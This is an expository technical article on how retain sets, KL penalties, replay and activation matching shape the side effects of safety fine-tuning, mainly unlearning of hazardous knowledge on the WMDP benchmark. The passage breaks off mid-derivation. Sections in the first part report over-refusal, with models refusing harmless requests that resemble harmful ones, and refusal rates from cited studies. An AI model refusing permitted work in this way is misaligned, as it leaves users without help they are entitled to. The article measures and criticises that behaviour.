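# How the Choice of Anchor Distribution Shapes the Side Effects of Safety Fine-Tuning

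## What an anchor is and what it is meant to protect

Safety fine-tuning is the further training of a finished language model to make it safer. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. Training changes those probabilities by adjusting the network's parameters, the numbers inside it. The same parameters are used for every task, so training meant to change how the model answers questions about pathogens can also change how it answers questions about school biology. These unintended changes are called side effects. To limit them, developers add an anchor to the training, which is a set of inputs on which the model's behaviour should stay the same, a frozen copy of the model that the trained model should stay close to, or both.

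### Three kinds of safety fine-tuning

Unlearning removes particular knowledge from a model. The developer picks a forget set, the examples that the model should stop being able to answer, and usually a retain set, examples on which its behaviour should not change. To test this, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 invent 200 authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each, trained models on all of them, and then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 authors and keep the rest. In safety work the target is dangerous knowledge. As a stand-in for it, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, assembled 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Unlearning can also disrupt answers to ordinary questions. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, asked unlearned models which pigment makes plants green. A model treated with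 RMU, a widely used unlearning method, correctly named chlorophyll, but wrote "This is a saaaa" when the same question followed a preface with terms such as "biosecurity".

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards responses that people prefer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. Contractors write example responses, and the model learns to imitate them. Contractors then rank several responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the first model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. During this last stage, the models fell behind GPT-3 on some tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, which Ouyang and colleagues called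 an "alignment tax". *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the score on a general set of tests before safety training minus the score after it, which leaves out any loss that those tests don't detect.

Human preference judgments can miss blandness. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open Olmo 3 models through post-training, the tuning that follows pretraining on raw text. The two main finished models wrote stories that beat the untuned model's in more than 97% of comparisons. But 16 stories written to one prompt amounted to only about 2.6 distinct ones, compared with 6.9 for the untuned model. Factual answers also become less varied. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares the untuned and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 questions, and the average number of distinct answers among ten samples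 falls from 9.26 to 3.58. Human preferences can't be blamed for all of this loss, because both comparisons cover several training stages. In one of the two Olmo lines, most of the loss came earlier, while the model was learning to imitate the outputs of two other models.

Refusal training pairs harmful requests with refusals. Its typical side effect is over-refusal, in which the model refuses harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o remove the harm from harmful training requests and keep the rest. For example, a request about how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became a question about retrieving office documents "legally and securely". An uncensored version of Llama 3 refused about 4% of these cleaned-up requests before refusal training, and all of them after training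 on the harmful requests alone. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracks the probability of refusal as a small Qwen model is fine-tuned and finds that it rises early on, even for a normal prompt.

Over-refusal was more conspicuous in 2023. Lambert (2026) recalls in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that chat models then declined to explain how to kill a Linux process, and attributes this to data guidelines and deployment settings as much as to the training method. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates of 2.3% to 4.3% for three open-weight models on 100,000 real user prompts, some of which may have deserved a refusal. The remaining over-refusal probably occurs on prompts close to harmful topics, so an average over everyday traffic hardly reflects it.

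### One objective with four choices in it

Most anchors fit a single formula:

**loss = safety loss + λ × distance(model, reference, measured on anchor data)**

Training drives the loss down. The safety loss is low when the model has forgotten, refuses, or earns a high reward. The second term is low when the model behaves like the reference on the anchor data, and it grows as their behavior diverges. Without that term, little stops the damage from spreading. Although *SHRED* (2026) proposes a method without a retain set, it lists broken language and high refusal rates among the results of training a model only to forget. Maini and colleagues likewise found that methods with access to retain data did better than those that only trained the model away from the forget set.

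The formula does not specify the anchor data, so the developer must choose which inputs to use. In principle, the retain set is all the training data outside the forget set, but few developers can store that much text or even get access to it. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) instead uses a mixture of data related to the forget set, such as other invented authors or harmless academic texts, and general text from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A neighbour set consists of retain examples chosen because they resemble the forget set in topic, entity, wording or sentence form. Replay mixes some data from an earlier training stage into the current one. In RLHF, the developer picks only the prompts. The model being trained writes the responses to which the penalty applies, so the anchor data change as the model does.

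A second decision is what the model should do on those inputs. It can reproduce the answers in a dataset, match the output probabilities of a frozen model, or match that model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes before producing an output. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan et al., 2025) similarly sorts unlearning objectives into text-based, distribution-based and activation-based. A model whose output probabilities serve as the standard is called the reference policy, after the reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses actions. It is usually frozen, though some methods update it slowly.

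The choice of target largely determines which distance is used. For dataset answers, it is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each correct token, averaged over the tokens. For activations, it is typically the squared distance between the trained and frozen models' vectors at the same layer on the same text, a method called activation matching. For output probabilities, it is usually KL divergence. Suppose the original model gave the correct token, "chlorophyll", a probability of 0.8. Cross-entropy is then −ln 0.8, about 0.22, and training will keep pushing the probability up towards 1. A penalty that compares the model with its frozen copy is already zero and resists movement in either direction. Training on dataset answers can therefore repair or even improve the model on the anchor data, while matching the frozen model preserves the original's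 mistakes along with its knowledge.

The remaining choice is the weight λ. *GRU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that λ is typically 1 in unlearning but that the forgetting term still tends to dominate the updates, so equal weights do not give the two terms equal influence. Values of λ also cannot be carried over from one method to another, because a squared distance between activations and a difference between log-probabilities are on different scales. Xue and colleagues put a weight α on the harmful examples and 1 − α on the harmless ones, which is equivalent to λ = (1 − α)/α. Their run on harmful requests alone had α = 1, so λ was 0. With α = 0.2, or λ = 4, the model still refused 71% of the cleaned-up requests, so a heavy weight is evidently not enough by itself to make an anchor effective.

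### KL divergence and its two directions

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes x, the two directions are

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

Both are zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise, but they are generally not equal. Each sum weights its terms by the distribution written first, and a program that estimates the sum by sampling draws its samples from that distribution.

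Take a harmless question that the reference answers 99% of the time and refuses 1% of the time. After safety training, the model refuses it half the time. With natural logarithms,

- KL(reference‖trained) = 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64
- KL(trained‖reference) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61

Now suppose the reference uses two openings equally often for a story prompt, and training leaves the model using one of them 99% of the time. The two values are then reversed, with a divergence of 1.61 when the reference comes first and 0.64 when the trained model does. If the trained model never used the second opening, the divergence would be infinite with the reference first, but only ln 2, about 0.69, with the trained model first.

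A KL penalty with the trained model as its first argument heavily penalizes a new habit, such as a refusal where the reference almost never refused, and penalizes a lost habit fairly lightly. Putting the reference first has the opposite effect. RLHF normally puts the trained model first, which Lambert calls reverse KL. This direction is also convenient for RLHF because one can estimate it by sampling responses from the model in training and averaging the difference between its log-probability and the reference's.

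Unlearning papers more often put the reference first in the KL divergence and sum over the whole vocabulary at each position of a fixed retain text. Maini and colleagues did so, and *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) calls this the standard choice. But *CALIBURN* (2026) and *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) both credit the retain penalty to Maini and colleagues and write it with the trained model first. Anyone comparing two "KL-regularised" methods therefore has to check the order in each formula.

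Lambert shows that minimising cross-entropy on a dataset is equivalent to minimising KL(data‖model), because the two differ only by a constant that training cannot change. Training on retain answers and matching a frozen model on retain text can therefore use the same distance, with the answers as the target in the first case and the frozen model's predictions in the second.

### How the familiar anchors fill the slots

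InstructGPT's training combined two anchors. Ouyang and colleagues maximised

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\pi(z)\right]$$

where r is the reward for response y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π_SFT is the model as it stood after imitating the contractors' examples, and z is text from pretraining. With the signs reversed, this is the general formula with two distance terms. The β term is a KL penalty and the γ term is replay. They had different jobs. Ouyang and colleagues used the KL penalty to keep the model from exploiting flaws in the reward model. The drop on public tests appeared with that penalty in place, and they added replay to reduce it.

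| Anchor | Inputs | Target behaviour | Distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain set, dataset answers | Questions outside the forget set | The answers in the dataset | Cross-entropy | λ, often 1 |
| Retain set, frozen probabilities | The same questions and answers | The original model's next-token probabilities | KL, usually with the original first | λ |
| Retain set, frozen activations | General text such as WikiText | The original model's activations at one layer | Squared distance | α |
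| KL penalty in RLHF | Training prompts with the model's own responses | The reference policy's probabilities | KL, with the trained model first | β |
| Replay | Text from an earlier training stage | The text itself | Cross-entropy | γ |

The α in the third row multiplies the retain term in Li and colleagues' method. It is unrelated to Xue and colleagues' α, which multiplies the safety term.

### Two ways for an anchor to fail

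An anchor can leave something valuable unprotected. In the comparison by Ling and colleagues, the model treated with RMU scored 56.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects. When a question from the hazardous benchmark preceded each MMLU question, the score fell to 29.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Their own method, which steers activations on the forgotten material towards those typical of retain data, scored 43.0% under the same conditions, which is much better but still a large loss. A penalty measured on ordinary text does not directly constrain how the model handles a harmless question that follows a hazardous one, and an ordinary MMLU score will not show this weakness.

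An anchor can also protect what was meant to change. With two methods that trained on retain answers, Maini and colleagues found that models first forgot and lost general ability, then regained the ability as the forgetting wore off. In RLHF, some of this conflict is by design, since the KL penalty applies to the same responses that the reward is supposed to change.

Li and colleagues ran into both failures when choosing their retain data. They had collected harmless biology and computer-security texts for this purpose, but their unlearning method, an early relative of RMU called CUT, worked better with WikiText. They attributed this to text close to the forget set teaching the model the removed knowledge again. With WikiText as the anchor, accuracy on the hazardous biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3% in a 7-billion-parameter model, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.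 Within MMLU, however, the model lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which the unused texts might have covered.

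## Why protecting some inputs leaves others exposed

Li and colleagues' model was meant to lose hazardous biology, but it also lost introductory virology, which depended on the same parameters. Updating one answer changes another by an amount that depends on how similarly the two answers rely on those parameters. This amount is easy to calculate for a single small training step.

### One step, two inputs

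Let θ be the list of the model's parameters and g_f the gradient of the safety loss, which gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent, the basic training rule, moves the parameters a short way against the gradient, from θ to θ − η·g_f, where the learning rate η is a small positive number. Let L_x be the loss on some other input x, such as a harmless question with its correct answer, and g_x the gradient of that loss. Treating L_x as a straight line over such a short distance gives

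$$L_x(\theta-\eta\,g_f)\;\approx\;L_x(\theta)-\eta\,(g_x\cdot g_f)$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If it is zero, the step does not change performance on x. If it is positive, performance on x improves along with safety, and if it is negative, performance on x gets worse.

Unlearning usually produces the negative case for inputs close to the forget set. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, raises the model's cross-entropy on the forget examples, so its safety loss is the negative of that cross-entropy. If learning a forget example would help the model with x, the cross-entropy gradients for the example and x point in similar directions, and reversing one of them makes their dot product negative. Unlearning therefore does the most harm to the model's performance on the inputs that more training on the forget set would most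 improve.

### What a strict anchor removes

A strict anchor rules out any step that would change the loss on the anchor data, at least to first order. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* applies one to safety training. The method computes gradients on a few small sets of general data and takes their span, meaning every direction that one can build by scaling and adding them. It then subtracts from the safety gradient the part that lies in this span:

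$$\tilde g_f = g_f - P g_f$$

where P is the projection onto the span. What remains is at right angles to every anchor gradient. Among all directions with that property, it is the one that lowers the safety loss fastest.

We can split g_x the same way into a part inside the span and a remainder r_x. Since the trimmed step has no component in the span, the change in the loss at x is about −η(r_x · g̃_f). The anchor therefore fully protects an input whose gradient is a combination of anchor gradients, but does nothing for one whose gradient is at right angles to all of them. An input in between can end up with a higher loss than it would with no anchor, because the part of the step that the anchor removed may have been offsetting the rest.

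The same paper tested how much a single anchor direction protects, using Qwen2.5-7B trained for safety with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. DPO alone cut accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, from 3.33% to 1.57%. Adding an anchor gradient from helpfulness data brought accuracy back only to 1.94%, while one from truthfulness data brought it to 3.17%. On a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers, the helpfulness anchor scored 88.7% and the truthfulness anchor 87.5%, the same as DPO alone. Keeping both gradients as separate directions gave 3.35% on SimpleQA and 90.7% on the other test. The differences are small, and the model could answer few of the factual questions to begin with, but the results follow the pattern that the algebra predicts.

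### A model with three weights

A linear model with three weights, each starting at 1, is enough to reproduce the whole effect. Its output is the sum of each weight times the matching feature of the input. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights is therefore the input, so the overlap between two inputs is their dot product. The forget input, (1,1,0), gives an output of 2, which unlearning has to bring to 0 with the smallest change to the weights, measured by the sum of squared changes. Two near inputs, (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), each share one feature with the forget input, while the distant input (0,0,1) shares none.

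| Anchor | Weights afterwards | Forget input (1,1,0) | Near input (1,0,0) | Near input (0,1,0) | Distant input (0,0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | (1,1,1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| None | (0,0,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0,0,1) | (0,0,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,0,0) | (1,−1,1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) | (1,1,1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With no anchor, the first two weights must fall by a total of 2. The smallest change that does this lowers each by 1, which takes both near outputs to 0. Anchoring the distant input changes nothing, because the third weight stays the same even without the anchor. A developer who tested this model only on the distant input would conclude that the anchor worked perfectly.

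An anchor on (1,0,0) holds the first weight at 1, so the whole change must come from the second weight, which falls to −1. The unprotected neighbour's output then drops twice as far as it did with no anchor. The anchor does even more harm to the input (1,−1,0), whose output was 0 before unlearning and would have stayed at 0 without the anchor, but becomes 2 with it.

Anchoring both near inputs makes forgetting impossible, because the forget input is their sum and its output must be the sum of their outputs. Replacing the strict anchors with a penalty doesn't help much. Suppose training minimises the squared output on the forget input plus λ times the squared changes in the outputs on the two near inputs. Each of the first two weights then falls by 2/(2 + λ). With λ = 1, the forget output ends at 2/3 and each near output at 1/3. For every λ, the forget output is exactly double each near output.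 Li and colleagues' trouble with harmless biology text may be an example of this.

Training can avoid this side effect if the forget input has a feature that neither neighbour has. If the forget input were (1,1,0,1), with a fourth weight also equal to 1, lowering that weight to −2 would bring the output to 0 without changing the output for either neighbour. Large networks have far more parameters than anchor examples, so they often have some freedom to make changes like this. How much they have depends on how they represent the material to be forgotten and the material to be kept.

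### Small KL penalties and the Fisher information

Most anchors are penalties and not strict bans. For a KL penalty, the first-order term vanishes, since the divergence is zero at the starting point and cannot go below zero. The penalty therefore exerts no force at all on the first step from the reference model. Once the parameters have moved by a small Δθ, the leading term is quadratic:

$$\mathrm{KL}\;\approx\;\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta\;=\;\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x)\cdot\Delta\theta\right)^2\right]$$

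Here x comes from the anchor data, y is a response drawn from the reference model's own probabilities, and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive those probabilities are to each direction of parameter change. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to describe how fine-tuning erodes a skill. The penalty is large for movement that strongly changes the model's predictions on the anchor data. It is zero for movement at right angles to all the gradients in the average, however much that movement changes predictions elsewhere, so a KL penalty, like a projection, does not protect predictions on other inputs from such movement.

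This quadratic form is older than language-model unlearning. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick et al., 2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation, a method for training a network on a new task without losing an old one. It penalizes the squared change in each parameter, weighted by that parameter's entry on the diagonal of the Fisher matrix for the old task. *CFA* (2026) states that, to leading order, a KL penalty towards the reference is elastic weight consolidation with the full Fisher matrix in place of the diagonal approximation. *FisherEdit* (2026), which concerns the editing of individual facts, derives a diagonal Fisher penalty from KL divergence on a chosen reference distribution. A developer who replaces the KL term with a Fisher penalty therefore still has to choose anchor data, because that choice determines which parameters are penalized most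 for changing.

Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, connects the quadratic penalty in elastic weight consolidation to the strict anchor. The method often uses an "empirical" Fisher matrix, built from the gradients of the actual training answers rather than sampled ones. Wiest shows that the resulting penalty is the first-order form of a requirement that the loss on each old example stay the same. Both kinds of anchor therefore depend on the dot product between the parameter change and each anchor gradient. The strict anchor requires these products to be zero, while the quadratic penalty grows with their squares.

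The quadratic approximation holds only for small changes, and *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) notes that it can be larger or smaller than the true KL divergence. In the previous section's example of a refusal rate rising from 1% to 50%, the quadratic formula, applied to the log-odds of refusing, gives 0.10, while the true divergence is 0.64 or 1.61, depending on the direction. For the two story openings, the formula gives 2.64, while the true divergence is 1.61 or 0.64. The two directions of KL agree for small changes, so the order of the arguments matters only when the model moves a fair distance, as refusal training is meant to make it do.

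### Damage close to the forget set

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, analyzed how this geometry affects unlearning in simple models and tested their analysis on image classifiers. They compare the unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the deleted examples, so they don't count losses that deletion itself would have caused. For linear regression, they prove that gradient ascent on one deleted example raises the squared error on a retained example roughly in proportion to the square of the two examples' dot product. In logistic regression, when the model unlearns several examples by training on random labels for them, the damage to a retained example depends on the part of it that lies in the span of the deleted ones.

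They also analyse what happens when the developer adds training on the entire retain set, which then serves as the anchor data. In the limit, the unlearned model agrees with the retrained one on every retained training example. It can still be wrong on a new input, even one close to the anchor data, by an amount that depends on the input's component in the forget span.

Dolgova and Stich trained a ResNet-56 network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and deleted half of the training images of couches. After gradient ascent, accuracy on all test images was 69.6%, compared with 72.1% for the model retrained without the deleted images. On test images of couches, it was 31.0%, compared with 49.6%. Influence unlearning, which estimates how the parameters would have differed without the deleted images, reached 71.5% overall but only 32.0% on couches. The overall score hardly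 reflects the drop on couches because they are only one of the 100 classes. After influence unlearning, accuracy on the couch images that were supposed to stay in the training set was also lower, at 74.6%, compared with 99.7% for the retrained model.

Their remedy changes the forgetting target rather than the anchor. It replaces the random labels on the deleted images with labels from a small network trained on the retained images most similar to them. Accuracy on the retained couch images was 97.4%, compared with 88.2% for random labels. On test couches, accuracy was 43.0%, higher than after gradient ascent but lower than the 50.2% for random labels. When they trained the small network on randomly chosen retained images instead, accuracy on test couches was 37.6%, but the difference from 43.0% is uncertain because the standard deviations over five runs were four to six points. Other researchers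 have changed the training on retained data. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, sample vulnerable neighbours more often, and *Machine Unlearning under Retain–Forget Entanglement* adds a second training phase that uses gradient projection to restore accuracy on closely related examples.

In language models, as in the toy model, damage from unlearning tends to shrink with distance from the forget set. In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) grouped Wikipedia passages into ten topics, drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each, and unlearned each set separately from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with three methods. They measured damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy. With gradient ascent on Llama, perplexity rose 5.2-fold on the forget set, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same topic and 2.4-fold on other topics. The order was the same in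 all six combinations of model and method, although the other two methods did far less damage at every distance.

Su and colleagues' distant passages clearly overlapped with the forget set, unlike the distant input in the three-weight model, so there is damage for an anchor of general text to prevent, at least when the unlearning method is as crude as gradient ascent without a retain term. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the passages varied less with distance from the forget set than perplexity did. It fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forget set, 3.6 on other passages about the same topic and 2.9 on passages about other topics.

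### What the model and the forget set contribute

If damage comes from overlap, a model that represents two subjects more separately should be damaged less by the same unlearning with the same anchor. Earlier evidence for this came from varying the data. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) chose forget and retain sets that were more or less mixed together in a model's internal representations. Every method they tried did worse on the more mixed sets, but the sets may also have differed in other ways that affected the results.

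Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, varied the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods fixed. They trained six language models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. In each layer block, they set aside a small group of parameters, made up of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units. Depending on the model, they let biology articles update only this group during 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. The larger this share, the further apart the representations of biology and non-biology text ended up.

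They then unlearned biology from all six, with non-biology articles as the retain set, and compared the models once the loss on biology text had risen by 0.4. Under a weighted form of gradient ascent and under RMU, the most entangled model degraded roughly four times as much on retain text as the most separated models. Under a third method, which pushes the parameters away from their original values while training on the retain set, it degraded about 1.3 times as much, a difference within the margin of error.

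The researchers also tested articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, subjects close to biology that they had left out of the retain set used for unlearning. Even with no anchor on these subjects, separation again helped by a factor of about four under weighted gradient ascent. Under RMU, the losses were too small to rank the models.

The result is good evidence that overlap causes some of the damage, since neither the texts nor the algorithms changed. It doesn't quite isolate the cause because, as Wybitul and colleagues point out, a different training procedure may have changed other properties of the models along with entanglement. They also measured the separation of internal representations, which is related to the overlap of gradients but not identical to it.

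The side effects also depend on the forget set itself. In *UPCORE*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) unlearned one topic at a time and measured the variance of each topic's hidden states, the model's internal representations of the questions. Unlearning a topic with higher variance tended to leave the model less useful, with a correlation of −0.71 across topics. A natural explanation under the linear picture is that a scattered forget set spans more directions, so fewer other inputs lie outside them, although Patil and colleagues don't put it this way.

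One method removes the 10% of forget examples that are the worst outliers and unlearns the rest. With gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, a composite score of usefulness fell from 0.43 to 0.18 with the full forget set, to 0.21 with a random 10% dropped, and to 0.35 with the outliers dropped. The model forgot the dropped examples anyway, a side effect that helps the developer. But it still did badly on questions close to the topic. Word overlap with the correct answers to these questions fell from 0.82 to 0.19 with the outliers dropped and to 0.14 with the full forget set, even though all of these runs included a retain set.

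Su and colleagues asked whether a developer could predict the damage from unlearning before running it. For each pair of a forget set and a test set, they computed 80 features from the texts and their embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning). They trained a regression model on these features to predict how much of the forgetting would leak into the test set, then tested it on topics that were not in its training data. The most predictive single feature was the distance between the average embeddings of the two sets.

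On Llama, that kind of distance alone ranked the pairs with a correlation of 0.43 for gradient ascent, and the full set of features raised this to 0.54. Elsewhere the paper reports a best rank correlation of 0.93 for gradient ascent under the same type of test, and it doesn't reconcile the figures. It is therefore hard to say how accurate the prediction is, but the distance between the two sets evidently accounts for much of it. A developer could use a ranking like this to decide where to put retain data, which takes less work than finding the weak spots after each run.

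### Where the linear picture stops holding

The first-order results all describe one small step from one point, but training takes many steps, and the gradients change along the way. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* measures the effect of this change by varying how often its method recomputes the anchor gradients. SimpleQA accuracy after DPO was 3.35% when the method recomputed them every five steps, 2.91% when it did so every ten steps, and 1.50% when it computed them only once, which was no better than using no anchor.

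Springer and colleagues explain how an initially harmless direction can turn harmful. They study the mirror image of the problem here, in which ordinary fine-tuning damages a model's safety, but the geometry is the same. After a short training time t, the parameters have moved by about

$$-t\,g+\tfrac{t^2}{2}\,Hg$$

where g is the gradient of the new task at the start and H the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the gradient turns as the parameters move. Suppose g is at right angles to the directions on which safety depends. The first term then does no harm, but Hg may well have a component in those directions. In that case the movement into them grows with t², and because the damage is quadratic in the movement, it grows with t⁴. It would be almost invisible at first and then rise steeply.

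The theorem applies only if that component is large enough, and Springer and colleagues did not measure it because doing so would take too much computation for models of this size. They did test a simpler prediction on models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters by putting the actual weight changes from seven fine-tuning datasets into the quadratic formula. When they trained all the weights, the score was high for most of the datasets that made the models more harmful, such as bad medical advice, and low for the benign ones. When they used LoRA, a common method that trains only small matrices added to the frozen weights, the score had no clear relation to harm.

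Wybitul and colleagues and Su and colleagues both trained with AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter separately. The parameters therefore do not move along the gradient, so a dot product of raw gradients is only a rough guide to how a training step affects the model's output on another input.

Patil and colleagues report the result that is hardest to reconcile with the simple theory. The similarity between the gradients of the forget topics and those of MMLU questions had almost no correlation (−0.02) with how much MMLU accuracy fell after unlearning. One likely reason is that a gradient taken before training describes only the first step, while their runs made several passes over the forget set. In the same study, the spread of the forget set's hidden states, a much cruder measure, predicted lost usefulness well.

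## General or same-field text as the retain set for hazardous knowledge

A developer who wants a model to forget hazardous biology can anchor it on general text, such as Wikipedia articles, or on harmless biology. If side effects depend on how much the anchor text overlaps with the hazardous material, general text may be too different from that material to protect the science around it, and harmless biology may be so similar that the model cannot forget. Most of the evidence on this choice comes from one benchmark and one family of unlearning methods, both from 2024.

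### The benchmark and its texts

Publishing truly dangerous questions would be a hazard, so for WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, Li and colleagues had experts write questions on knowledge that precedes, borders on or forms part of dangerous knowledge. They held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive and used them as a private test. Both models they tested scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a fair substitute for the private ones. The version of the benchmark that Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) used in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* has 3,668 questions, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry.

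The training texts are separate from the questions. The biology forget set contains research papers that the experts had used to write questions, and the computer security forget set contains passages from the code-sharing site GitHub. For the same-field retain set in biology, Li and colleagues collected papers from across the field, left out any in the forget set, and used keywords to screen out topics that the questions cover. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were less sure that the gain in safety would justify the loss of general ability.

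### How RMU works

Li and colleagues first tried to push the model towards the activations of a novice. Their early method, CUT, subtracted the activations for a prompt such as "You are an expert at bioterrorism" from those for the same prompt with "novice" in it, and moved the activations on hazardous text in the resulting direction. RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, uses a random direction instead. Its loss is

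$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{forget}}\left\|h_\theta(x)-c\,u\right\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{retain}}\left\|h_\theta(x)-h_0(x)\right\|^2$$

Here h_θ(x) is the vector of activations at one chosen layer of the model in training, and h₀(x) is the vector at the same layer of the frozen original. Before training, the developer draws a random unit vector u, which stays fixed. Each training step uses a few hazardous passages and a few retain passages. The first term pulls the activations on all hazardous passages towards the single point cu. The second pulls the activations on retain passages towards their values in the frozen model. Training changes only the weights in the chosen layer and the two layers before it.

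Dang and colleagues ran RMU on Zephyr-7B, a chat model, at layer 7 with c = 6.5, α = 1,200 and WikiText as the retain set. Accuracy fell from 63.7% to 28.8% on the biology questions and from 43.5% to 28.8% on the computer security questions. Guessing would give 25% on both. MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 56.8%.

After such training, the later layers receive nearly the same vector whatever the hazardous text is about, so they have little information to base an answer on. Dang and colleagues measured the model's highest next-token score, a rough indicator of its confidence, and found that it was generally lower on WMDP questions after RMU than before. This helps explain why RMU models often respond to hazardous prompts with gibberish.

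RMU works poorly at layers where the activations on hazardous text are already longer than c. Adaptive RMU, a variant by Dang and colleagues, sets the target's length at five times the original length of those activations and leaves the retain term unchanged. At layer 7, it lowered the biology score further, to 23.7%, and MMLU accuracy to 55.0%.

### What WikiText protects

Same-field text can bring hazardous knowledge back, as Li and colleagues suspected. The retain term pulls activations towards those of the frozen model, which still has the knowledge. Li and colleagues used WikiText instead, and accuracy fell on MMLU's virology and computer security but held up on college biology and college computer science. They attributed the losses to the choice of anchor, since general articles do not show where hazardous knowledge ends, and released the same-field texts for others to try. More than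 two years later, Ling and colleagues still used WikiText by default in their WMDP experiments.

How well a general anchor preserves other knowledge also depends on what is being unlearned. Dang and colleagues used Adaptive RMU, with WikiText as the anchor, to unlearn the MMLU subjects of economics, law and physics. At layer 7, accuracy on these subjects fell to between 23.8% and 27.0%, and accuracy on the rest of MMLU fell from 58.9% to 39.4%. These subjects presumably overlap more with the rest of MMLU than virus engineering does. The small MMLU loss after WMDP unlearning may therefore be due as much to how little hazardous biology overlaps with most MMLU subjects as to the anchor.

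### Replacing WikiText with same-field text

Dang and colleagues compared the two kinds of retain set directly in an appendix. They reran Adaptive RMU on Zephyr-7B at every layer from 3 to 31, replacing WikiText with the biology and computer-security retain sets. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Retain set | Layer | Hazardous biology | Computer security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 63.7 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
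| WikiText | 7 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 55.0 |
| Same-field | 7 | 62.6 | 33.3 | 57.6 |
| Same-field | 6 | 28.1 | 24.6 | 30.1 |
| Same-field | 8 | 49.9 | 33.9 | 38.3 |
| Same-field | 10 | 29.6 | 25.1 | 29.3 |

At 26 of the 29 layers, biology accuracy stayed between 62.0% and 64.6%, so unlearning removed almost none of the model's biology knowledge. At layers 6 and 10 it did remove that knowledge, but it also removed nearly everything else, including knowledge of the subjects that WikiText had protected. The only partial success was in computer security at layer 7, where accuracy fell by ten points and the MMLU score barely changed.

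Dang and colleagues attribute the failure to overlap in wording. They sampled 1,000 documents from each set and measured what share of the words in a retain document also occur in a forget document. The average was 20.8% for biology and 27.5% for computer security, and for two-word sequences it was 5.5% and 12.3%. This is weak evidence because the count appears to include common words such as "the", there is no figure for WikiText to compare it with, and the one partial success came in the field with more overlap. Overlap between the model's activations on the two sets would be a better measure.

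A more serious limitation is that they kept the settings from the WikiText runs, including α = 1,200. A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that forgetting requires the activations on hazardous text to move by a vector t, and that whenever they move by some Δ, the activations on retain text move by a fraction s of Δ. The loss is then

$$\|t-\Delta\|^2+\alpha s^2\|\Delta\|^2$$

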